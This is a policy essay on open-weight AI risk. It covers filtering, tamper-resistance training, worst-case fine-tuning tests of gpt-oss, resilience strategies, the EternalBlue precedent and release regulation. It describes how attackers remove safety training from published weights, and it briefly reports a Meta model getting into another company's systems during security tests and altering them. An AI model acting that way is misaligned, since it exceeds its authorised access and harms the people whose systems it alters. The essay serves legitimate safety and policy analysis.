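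Researchers are trying to make knowledge filtered out of a model's training data harder to restore. In *DETER* (2026), Glarou and Jaggi removed medical text, as a harmless substitute for weapons knowledge, and then used some of it to train the model to predict such text badly. A model with about a billion weights then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to predict medical text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data, 20 times as many as after filtering alone. The ratio was only three for the smallest model they tried, so the method may become more useful as models grow. Still, 2.09 million tokens is only about as much text as 15 to 20 novels.

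In that study, filtering alone resisted attack for about 100,000 tokens, compared with 305 million in the earlier one. The models, subjects and definitions of success were all different, so a resistance figure means little without details of the test. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute that filtering explains the resistance O'Brien and colleagues found, because a model that lacks some information may still learn it quickly. Their evidence comes from much shorter attacks.

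A developer might also confine the dangerous knowledge to one part of a model during training and cut that part out before release. Maiwald and colleagues point out that this produces two models, a complete one for trusted users and a limited one for everyone else. Selected defenders could then keep an ability that the public weights lack. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers have so far shown the technique only at small scale.

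### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also try to make a finished model tamper-resistant, training it so that later changes don't remove its safeguards. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced TAR, which simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights until the attacks stop working. They tested the resulting models against up to 26 attacks, including many not used in training, and reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of fine-tuning steps, whereas earlier safeguards had broken after a handful.

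They assumed that the attacker had a limited budget, such as 500 training steps, and would not spend a large share of the cost of training a model from scratch. An attacker with that much computing power could build a model without safeguards. But most serious attackers would probably have a budget somewhere in the enormous range between 500 steps and training a new model.

Later tests of TAR were less favourable. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to use it, partly because two other groups had found that it resisted retraining poorly and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. According to Casper and colleagues, the inventors of such methods often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but the best result that outside testers have confirmed is resistance to several hundred training steps. Part of this difference comes from the units, since one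 step can use many examples. But outside testers also try attacks that the inventors didn't think of, as real attackers would.

An attack on published weights has to succeed only once, because the attacker can share the altered model. If removing the safeguards costs $10,000 and 1,000 people use the altered model, the cost is $10 per user. Tamper resistance therefore has to stop the most capable person willing to share the altered model, and making removal too expensive for an ordinary user achieves little.

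### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

A developer that can't count on its safeguards lasting can at least test how dangerous the model would be without them. OpenAI did this in 2025 before it published gpt-oss, a pair of open models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe how the company trained the larger model to stop refusing harmful requests and to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical experts and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, who could retrain such a model but not build one from scratch.

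They compared the result with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged that o3 was below its High capability level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests, by one point, and did worse on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528. It was generally the best open model in biology, though on most tests another open model came close to the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to release. It never beat o3 in hacking, and no model got through the simulated networks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group reviewed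 this work and concluded that the retrained model did not reach High capability in either area. The results contributed to the decision to publish.

OpenAI did not retrain the rival open models in the same way, so it probably underestimated them and made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. Other choices may have made gpt-oss look safer. The training sets were fairly small, the tools were simple, and nobody put back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI also had an interest in the result, although SecureBio's involvement reduces that concern.

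The study suggests that mild filtering does little. OpenAI filtered out some hazardous text and roughly halved several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar model trained without the halving. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove the subject almost completely, which may explain why their models had learned so much less about it.

Few developers followed OpenAI's example at first. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open model, gpt-oss, that had undergone such a test before release. In July, Thinking Machines reported one for its Inkling models. It trained versions that would comply with harmful requests and found them comparable to open models that people could already download. This test seems narrower than OpenAI's, because the company describes removing refusals but not trying to make the models better at causing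 harm. In November, Tse and colleagues recommended worst-case testing as a necessary step before any developer publishes a leading model's weights.

### What the UK institute ranked highest

In August 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* rated the available methods and listed training data curation and full-access audits among the most important. Curation, which includes filtering, is meant to reduce the risk. Full-access audits measure the risk by letting testers examine and modify the weights, as OpenAI's staff did with gpt-oss. The institute thought people could easily undo current tamper-resistant training and trivially switch off external filters. It also suggested making a harmful model obsolete by publishing a safer one, though this did not work quickly with Stable Diffusion 1.5.

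These ratings were the best guesses of the institute's technical staff. Some of its researchers had just helped write *Deep Ignorance*, which may have improved their opinion of filtering, but others later worked on the protein study that showed filtering's limits. An international group of researchers still regarded data curation as a state-of-the-art method in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out before the less favourable results of October.

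Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in training data, training methods, testing, staged release and model tracing. For example, researchers don't know whether a model can acquire a dangerous ability from harmless text that every filter would pass. They have no standard set of attacks for worst-case testing, and most tests try only retraining, although there are many other ways to modify a model. It is also unclear whether safeguards can resist tampering well enough to be a meaningful barrier, since thousands of retraining steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

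The list also covers ways for a developer to keep some control over a model that runs on other people's machines. The developer could tie the model to secure hardware, which few people own, or publish it in encrypted form, so that users need the developer's help each time they run it. Encryption would come close to making a release recallable, but current tools can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, a tiny fraction of the number in GLM-5.2.

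### What a test on release day can prove

A test before release covers only the attacks the testers know about and can afford. O'Brien and colleagues accept that their attacks give a lower bound on how badly a model could behave, because somebody else may find a stronger attack. This limit is acceptable for a hosted model because the provider can respond to each new attack, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. But safeguards in published weights have to withstand every attack that anyone invents while copies exist. If there is a 20% chance each year that somebody finds a cheap way to remove a safeguard, it has an 80% chance of lasting one year but only a 33% chance of lasting five.

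People may also find ways to get more out of the same weights, so a small gain from a developer's best methods is only weak evidence that nobody will ever get a large one. OpenAI's extra training in hacking barely improved gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues attribute this partly to the extensive general training the model had already received. But in 2026 Z.ai more than doubled its models' score for writing exploits between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 without changing the base model.

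Cheaper computing has a similar effect. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss could solve 75% of their professional-level hacking challenges given 367 attempts at each. They thought needing so many attempts would probably deter someone who wanted to stay unnoticed on a live system, but not necessarily a well-funded group searching open-source code in private. As prices fall, more people will be able to afford those attempts.

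A comparison with other models probably stays valid longer than a finding that a model is safe. If a new tool makes gpt-oss better at hacking, it will probably do the same for DeepSeek R1, so gpt-oss may still add little to what attackers already have. But both models will be more dangerous. Wallace and colleagues therefore warn developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

An old model's safeguards will still matter in 2028 if newer models, though better overall, are less useful to an attacker. For example, if developers learn to filter dangerous biology out of new models thoroughly, an older model without such filtering could become the best one available for a biological attack.

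Tse and colleagues would allow for some of this uncertainty by setting a lower capability limit for open models than for hosted ones, so an ability acceptable in a hosted model might rule out publishing the weights. They also want developers to test again after any material change to the training, the tools or the form of release. Both proposals are sensible, although nobody knows how large the safety margin should be. If published weights fail a later test, the developer can hold back its next model and warn defenders, who will then have to deal with the copies already in circulation.

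## What resilience strategies assume about diffusion

Once the safeguards in published weights have failed, the only protection left is whatever society has built outside the model. Resilience strategies plan for this from the start. They differ a good deal in detail, but the argument for relying on them has four premises:

1. Dangerous capabilities will spread, whatever any one developer does.
2. Restricting access only delays the spread.
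3. Society can have defences ready in time.
4. When the defences fail, society can absorb the harm and learn from it.

If all of these are true, most effort should go into defences, and it matters fairly little that nobody can recall a released model.

### Adapting to what has already spread

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. The definition holds fixed which models exist and who has them, so adaptation means changing other things. This suits published weights well, because nobody can recall them.

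Society can make a harmful use of AI harder or riskier to attempt (avoidance), stop an attempt from succeeding (defence), or limit the damage afterwards (remedy), to use the terms of Bernardi and colleagues. If terrorists want to use AI to attack a power grid, police forces can cooperate across borders to catch them, utilities can use AI to repair flaws before the attack, and hospitals can keep backup generators while engineers practise restarting the grid. Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean the capacity to keep adapting by spotting new risks, choosing responses and checking whether they worked.

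Bernardi and colleagues expect capabilities to spread partly because training gets cheaper. The computing used to train GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3 used. They want adaptation to complement restrictions rather than replace them, and they recommend releasing models in stages to give society more time to adapt.

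In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should centre their policy on resilience and reject nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. They propose early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and incentives for defenders to adopt AI. They also propose open releases, which promote competition and give more defenders access to AI.

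Narayanan and Kapoor admit that open releases might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. That advice works much less well for open releases than for a grant programme. A government can close a grant programme that fails, but changing course on open releases would stop only later ones.

### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner explains why restricting a dangerous capability gets harder every year. Training the best model keeps getting more expensive, but a terrorist needs only one that is good enough, and the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability keeps falling. Toner thinks a capability that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip just a couple of years later.

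Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps falling. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Real nuclear technology did not develop this way, which is one reason controls on it have lasted.

Toner proposes treating the gap between the best models and the widely available ones as an adaptation buffer. The buffer begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when anyone can get it. Toner argues that society should use this time to build defences, with or without AI. Governments and developers can lengthen the buffer by forecasting dangers earlier or by delaying open releases, a restriction Toner favours only as a way to gain time.

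Whether a buffer is long enough depends on the defence. Most estimates from 2026 put open models two to eight months behind closed ones, and Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected defenders about five months. A browser maker can repair hundreds of flaws in that time. Updating DNA screening software against AI-designed toxins took ten months. Researchers have worked for decades on a universal flu vaccine, which is also on Toner's list of defences. An early forecast helps, and Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. But no plausible forecast would provide enough time for every defence on the list.

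Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short, or the necessary changes too hard. Someone may also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would end the buffer before anyone knew it had begun.

### When the defences are not ready

The objection from irreversibility is that nobody can undo a release if the defences prove inadequate. Defenders would then have to improve them while attackers already have the model, and the improved defences would have to hold for as long as the copies stay dangerous.

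The case for restricting a model first is that a government can still build defences if it later loses control of the model, though it may have to hurry. If it relies on defences instead and finds them too weak, it can't go back to restricting that model. This argument doesn't assume that defences will fail or that withholding a model would contain it for long.

Bernardi and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They warn that some risks could cause permanent damage if society leaves them unchecked even briefly, and that AI may create such risks faster than institutions can respond. Their comparison with smoking is discouraging, because societies took decades to act after its dangers were widely understood.

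The objection applies to anyone who treats resilience as a reason to publish now or not to restrict models. It has little force against someone who wants to build defences and withhold the most dangerous models in the meantime.

### One per cent a year

Small yearly risks add up, so it matters how long the defences have to hold. If a released model creates a 1% chance of catastrophe every year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 50 years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39.5%.

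If the yearly risk of catastrophe starts at 1% but improving defences halve it every five years, the total chance never exceeds about 7.5%, even if the copies last for ever. This is because the yearly risks add up to a finite sum.

The table adds two less favorable cases. In one, the risk halves every five years but never falls below 0.2%, perhaps because some equipment never gets updated. In the other, developers publish a new model every year. Each model adds a risk of only 0.13% in its first year, which also halves every five years.

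| Yearly risk | Chance of catastrophe within 10 years | 50 years | 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 86.6% |
| Starts at 1%, halves every five years | 5.6% | 7.4% | 7.5% |
| The same, but never below 0.2% | 5.6% | 13.0% | 35.5% |
| A new model every year, each starting at 0.13% | 4.9% | 35.4% | 85.8% |

A resilience strategy therefore has to keep reducing the risk, not just hold it at a level that seems tolerable this year. The last row is the most worrying, because defenders steadily reduce the danger from every model and still end up with a total risk of about 1% a year, as new releases add risk as fast as the defences remove it. The calculation for this row adds together the risks from each model, which overstates the danger if attackers switch from each model to the next.

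If defenders made progress at the usual pace, five years before the release would cut the 7.5% to about 3.8%, while five months would cut it only to about 7%. A short buffer therefore helps much only if defenders work much faster during it than they otherwise would, which is why Toner calls for large projects and urgency.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the 1%. They argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because we have no record of similar events, as we do for car accidents, and no precise model, as we do for poker. They are right that nobody knows the probability.

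The comparison between the rows still holds with a different starting figure, though. A constant risk of 0.1% a year adds up to 4.9% over 50 years, and the total keeps growing, while a risk that starts at 0.1% a year and halves every five years never adds up to more than 0.8%.

### EternalBlue

In 2017, attackers used a leaked hacking tool, EternalBlue, against a Windows flaw that already had a free fix. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had built the tool after finding the flaw in the way Windows computers share files. According to Wikipedia's *WannaCry ransomware attack*, the agency kept the flaw for its own use instead of reporting it to Microsoft.

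Then the NSA lost control of the tool. A group called the Shadow Brokers posted screenshots showing the names of stolen files, and Microsoft published a patch on 14 March 2017. Gianpaolo Russo, a fellow at Indiana University, infers that the agency had warned the company. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue itself on 14 April. *Hackers Warn of ‘Microsoft Apocalypse’ After Latest NSA Leaks* (Roberts, 2017), Fortune's report that day, needed an update by the evening because Microsoft had announced that it had already patched the flaws.

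Defenders had a month's head start, because a free fix was available before the leak. But on 12 May, 59 days after the patch, a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread between computers, locking files and demanding payment. It hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. The security company Cynet puts the clean-up cost at over $8 billion, though other estimates are lower.

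WannaCry affected 595 family doctors' practices and 81 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services in England's National Health Service (NHS), according to HuffPost's *NHS Cyber 'Wannacry' Attack Could Have Been Avoided With 'Basic' Security*. Hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments in a week, and patients in five areas had to travel further for emergency care, according to *NHS cyber attack* from the ICO, the British data protection regulator.

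NotPetya followed on 27 June, 105 days after the patch. It entered through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and spread around the world, crippling the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no real way to recover their files. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. NotPetya used EternalBlue but also stole passwords, so one unpatched computer could expose patched ones on the same network.

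Infosecurity Magazine's *NHS and Government to Blame for WannaCry, Says NAO* reports that officials told NHS trusts in 2014 to plan their move away from Windows XP, and that NHS Digital, the service's technology agency, sent critical alerts about the patch in March and April 2017. According to the security company Tripwire, Microsoft had written patches for Windows XP and Server 2003 at about the same time but had not made them public, so some owners of old computers could not have followed advice to patch.

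EternalBlue therefore counts against assuming that defences are ready once a fix exists. Its implications for absorbing harm and learning from it are less clear. A security researcher stopped the first version of WannaCry on the evening of the attack by activating a kill switch in the program, and the hospitals recovered. But 46 days later NotPetya could still use the same exploit, and Cynet found new WannaCry victims more than two years after the outbreak. The danger from EternalBlue has presumably fallen a long way since then as people have replaced their old computers, although anyone can still download the exploit.

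### Whether society is on track

Advocates of resilience seem to have become less confident about the defences. The essay *AI as Normal Technology* held that AI tools for finding software flaws tend to favour defenders. In slides of the same name based on the essay, Narayanan answered a question about preparedness for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track."

By September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan thought it plausible that AI agents would upset the balance between attack and defence in hacking, and admitted they had underestimated how quickly such abilities could improve (*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, 2026). In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan called resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, while still expecting highly capable models to remain widely available (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026).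 In testimony to two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives, Nick Leiserson asked Congress to strengthen American institutions for "the coming storm" (*Upheaval, Action, Leadership*, 2026).

Defences have been neglected, which is a good reason to spend more on them. But it is also a reason not to count on them when deciding whether to publish a model this year, because only the defences people have already installed matter for that decision.

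### Threats without a patch

One company could write a patch for EternalBlue and send it to most of the computers at risk, but other threats may have no fix. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom writes that we cannot un-invent what we have invented. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered an easy way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Nobody could have kept this secret for long or removed glass and metal from the world, and a few people would have destroyed cities whatever the punishment.

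Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. He counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of over half of global economic output for more than a decade. The danger arises under today's conditions, in which governments can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no authority can reliably make countries cooperate, and people's motives vary enough that some would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

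In this account, a vulnerability closes when people develop an affordable protection or lose the ability to do the damage. If neither happens, the world stays vulnerable permanently, and a resilience strategy would have to rely on preventing every attempt. This case corresponds to the rows of the table where the risk stops falling.

Bostrom thinks that once a dangerous capability with no defence has spread, preventing its misuse would take extremely effective policing. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and calculates that at about $140 per person a year it would cost less than 1% of the world's economic output. He says little about the political dangers of such a system. Toner and Kapoor both oppose strict nonproliferation partly because enforcing it would become invasive. But if a capability with no defence spread, governments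 might watch the whole population instead of a few dozen AI developers, which would be a far greater loss of freedom.

Nobody knows whether such a capability exists. Bostrom treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it's false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), a response to an earlier version of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable and warns against relying too heavily on government. Biological weapons are the obvious candidate, but they still require materials, equipment and skill. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore focus on screening purchases, which works against terrorists with or without AI. Bostrom agrees that controlling materials can work well, except when the ingredients are already widely available.

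### The reply that restriction fails too

Weak defences do not make restriction more effective. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) argues that attackers already have open models only months behind the closed ones and can remove their safety training. Stopping the spread would require more cooperation than the United States and China have managed over Taiwan, Iran or climate change. The NSA's experience supports his argument, since one of the world's most secretive organisations could not keep its own tool from leaking.

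Restriction can also weaken defenders. Saxe points out that defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their software before releasing it. Defenders also have more reason to adopt AI quickly because they are already losing, whereas a skilled team of attackers can already break into any organisation it likes. The NSA, for example, left everyone else exposed by keeping the Windows flaw secret for its own use. Earlier disclosure would have given the hospitals longer to install a patch.

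In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that nonproliferation depends on a single chokepoint. A breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat it overnight. They expect it to fail eventually, and say the damage would be greater if nobody had prepared. They think restriction can delay diffusion by a few months at most. As a precedent for resilience, they cite worms, programs that spread through networks by themselves and caused billions of dollars in damage in the internet's early years. Society responded with better software, faster patching and rewards for people who reported flaws, without restricting access to computers. They concede that the transition was painful, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended.

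Evidence that restriction fails is a good argument against restricting AI and doing nothing else, but it doesn't show that defences succeed, because both can fail. The history of computer worms shows that society can survive repeated failures when each one is limited and the software can be repaired, but it provides little reason to expect the same of an engineered pandemic.

The point about defenders also supports access to capable models more than it supports publishing their weights. Saxe himself wants the best closed models to be widely available, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse. That would give defenders most of what they need, and a provider could still withdraw the model. He wants more American open weights mainly because he fears that Chinese models will end up running commands on much of the democratic world's infrastructure, which he judges a bigger danger than helping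 attackers.

A few months of restriction can be an adaptation buffer, giving people time to build defences before a capability spreads. They may not use that time, just as some NHS trusts ignored a free patch for two months. But those trusts would hardly have been safer if the Shadow Brokers had published EternalBlue before the patch was available.

The reply does not address what a government should do if it learns, a year after a release, that the defences are not working. It could spend more on the defences, control materials more tightly or watch people more closely. Each of these takes time, during which attackers would still have the model.

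## Rules for deciding what to release and publish

If a government discovers after a release that the defences are too weak, it has few good options, so rules about releases have to apply mainly beforehand. They can therefore be compared by what a developer must do or prove before publishing the weights. In late 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union required developers to get permission first. China had started to require registration, but it planned to approve open releases automatically.

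### Four proposals

In July 2024 NTIA advised the US government not to restrict open weights for the time being, but to collect evidence about the risks and be ready to act on it. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the part of NTIA's report that compares the options, gives several reasons for caution about restrictions. For example, a size limit would miss some of the worst uses, because people make child sexual abuse images with models well below the report's 10-billion-weight minimum for a dual-use model. And if other countries kept publishing weights, the risks would persist whatever the United States did.

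Monitoring requires nothing of developers before release, so it is tolerable only if models become more dangerous in small steps. In comments to NTIA, Anthony Barrett proposed that developers first offer a model through controlled access and publish the weights only after enough time has passed without substantial harm.

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations would put the burden of proof on the developer. Under their tiered system, developers could still release most models openly. If a model crossed a danger threshold, the developer would either let only vetted researchers download it, much as UK Biobank does with medical data, or let people use it in a closed environment without receiving the weights. Some models might never qualify for open release. The closed environment seems much better, since Meta also vetted the people who received LLaMA but still lost control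 of it within a week.

Özcan and colleagues leave setting the thresholds to AI safety institutes and other experts. Until those thresholds exist, each company decides for itself. In 2025 Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while anyone could download DeepSeek's updated R1, which scored higher than Opus 4 on general tests. General scores are a poor guide to weapons skills, but there was no common test to determine whether R1 was dangerous too.

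Dries Buytaert, the founder of the free website software Drupal, would allow publication by default and make developers responsible for testing. In *Responsibility follows control*, he would let a government block a release only if it had clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing models and tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. By catastrophic he means mass deaths or something comparable, which excludes ordinary fraud. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open model was this dangerous, though he thought one eventually would be.

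Such a demanding standard would stop officials from blocking a model out of vague alarm. But the developer has most of the evidence until the weights are public, so the standard also requires mandatory testing and a waiting period. A single country will also struggle to show that blocking helps. If a Chinese company is likely to publish an equivalent model next month, an American ban achieves little, even though a ban in both countries might have worked.

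Commey proposes that the developer write a memorandum for each release decision. The developer would state the period it covers and the groups it affects, estimate each group's chance of having the capability with and without a release, and give the evidence. The developer would also list events that should reopen the decision, such as a new foreign model, a large fall in running costs, signs that people are removing the safeguards, or defenders' failure to install promised protections.

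These triggers are much more useful after a decision to withhold, when the developer can still publish if a foreign equivalent appears or wait longer if the defenders are behind schedule. The memorandum also doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, and nobody has measured most of the numbers it requires. Its main benefit is probably that outsiders could later check the developer's reasons against what happened.

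### What Europe can withdraw

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers who publish smaller models under a free licence can skip some of the Act's paperwork. This exemption doesn't apply above the threshold, where the developer must also test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

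A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. Developers who sign it promise to put a model on the market only after judging its systemic risks acceptable. They make that judgment themselves, so the code is not a licensing system. Özcan and colleagues note that, because an open model is hard to monitor after release, the code encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards beforehand, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on the model.

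Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, with ordinary products in mind. Withdrawing a system means stopping its further supply, while recalling it means getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling it. A developer can withdraw open weights by deleting the official copy and asking Hugging Face to remove others. European companies would then have good reason to stop using the model. But a recall depends on whoever has the product cooperating. People return a faulty toaster to avoid a kitchen fire, whereas someone using a model to attack others has no such reason to delete it. The Commission's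 powers will therefore protect people from dangerous open weights mainly by making developers more careful before they publish.

### The American exemption

Under the June 2026 executive order, developers may let the US government test advanced models before release. On 4 August the White House described its testing framework to leading AI companies. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026) that open models would be exempt. According to 新华网's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the framework covered only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities.

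The exemption may not have lasted. Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) cited people familiar with the meeting as saying that the framework could include open models later. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a report that the White House was preparing to include them once they matched the best closed models. But in September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the government had still not published the framework, so outsiders could not check whether it had changed. The last position officials are known to have given companies is that open weights are exempt.

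If irreversibility matters, exempting open-weight models from government review is backwards, because the government then reviews only the models that a provider could still switch off. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes how Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got into another company's systems during security tests and altered them. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, and doing so would have exempted that version from review.

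Defenders of the exemption reply that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy answers that people can bypass the safeguards of closed models too. A better answer may be that testers can remove the safeguards themselves and measure what the model can do without them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

MacCarthy would ban models that fail the review, and thinks a ban could work because most people get weights from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on large cloud companies' servers. That is probably right about ordinary businesses, but the history of leaked models suggests that a ban would do little to stop determined people once copies were circulating, so it would need to come before publication.

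The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, doesn't seem to fill the gap. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of this. Mascellino mentions no separate provision for open weights, although Meta and Nvidia, which both publish them, signed. A company can carry out all four layers before it publishes a model, but it can't monitor the copies afterwards. The accord is also voluntary, and no Chinese company signed it.

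### Registration in China

China's government has wanted both openness and control. Webster judged in August that the government had not yet decided how to balance the two (*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). A month earlier, officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's top AI models, according to The Straits Times (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, 2026).

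On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. The commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) invited comments until 15 November, but companies had to start registering exports of these technologies immediately. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) gives the proposed thresholds, citing a social media account affiliated with state television. They cover models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, have more than 2 trillion weights or rank among the world's ten most capable. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would exceed the size threshold.

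China's proposed export rules would not generally restrict open releases. In 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a ministry spokesperson said that companies publishing AI technology openly would get automatic licences, allowing them to export almost as soon as they had reported it. Technology that is already public falls outside the rules. The state-affiliated account said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to publish their models openly. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the proposals also do not cover access to models through their providers' servers.

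The draft would set tighter limits on some kinds of AI, banning exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code and restricting AI-assisted searches for software vulnerabilities. Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, so how the draft would apply to it might depend on whether officials saw it as a general model or a hacking tool.

Registration can give Chinese officials notice of a model while its weights are still private, although the licence is automatic and does not require the developer to show that the model is safe. The American framework, as first described to companies, does not provide such notice for open models. Beijing would also have an administrative way to stop a particular release if it ever wanted to.

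### Dangerous experiments and the papers about them

The United States regulates dangerous biology mostly through research funding. A 2024 White House policy requires institutions that take federal money to identify risky experiments before they start. If an experiment could make a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, the federal department funding it must approve it first. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a stricter replacement and, until it was ready, a halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more harmful or easier to spread. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years.

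The government has much less control over publication. Funders can ask researchers to plan how they will communicate risky results. But a presidential directive from 1985 keeps unclassified basic research as free of restrictions as possible, and makes classification the normal way to control results that threaten national security. Biology has no equivalent of the born-secret doctrine for nuclear weapons. If a journal accepts an unclassified paper, the government can usually only give advice, as it did with the bird flu studies in 2012.

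AI policy has no real equivalent of this pre-experiment check, since none of these American or European rules requires approval to train a model. American funding conditions also apply only to American-funded research, so they would probably not have covered the team that synthesised horsepox, which worked in Canada with a private company.

### Three rules and one model

Suppose an American developer finishes a model in January, and it answers virology questions better than any model people can download. Nobody knows whether it would help a novice in a laboratory. Researchers could find out by July by running a trial, and companies that make DNA would need until November to prepare their screening software for the sequences the model can design.

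The developer could follow any of three rules. It could release the weights unless somebody shows that they would cause serious harm, withhold them unless somebody shows that they are safe, or take reversible steps first and say in advance what would make it publish.

| What happens | Release unless harm is shown | Withhold unless safety is shown | Reversible steps first |
|---|---|---|---|
| January: model finished | Publish the weights | Keep them private | Host the model with biology filters, and start the trial |
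| July: trial finds serious help for novices | Too late to withdraw the weights | Keep them private | Keep them private, and review again in November |
| July: trial finds no clear effect | Weights already public | Keep them private | Publish |

Under the rule of releasing unless harm is shown, high test scores in January would probably not stop publication, because the 2025 trial found no clear benefit to novices despite such scores. The rule also gives the developer little reason to look for harm, since finding it would stop the release. Somebody else would have to pay for the search and finish it before the release.

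Withholding a model unless it is shown to be safe has the opposite problem, in that it can easily become a permanent ban if the developer doesn't set a standard of proof beforehand. It is very hard to prove that something has no effect. Suppose 5% of novices succeed without the model. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 600 people to rule out a rise to 10%, even if the model made no difference. That is about four times as many as took part in 2025. The trial still wouldn't show what experts could do with the model, or what novices could do after somebody had retrained it.

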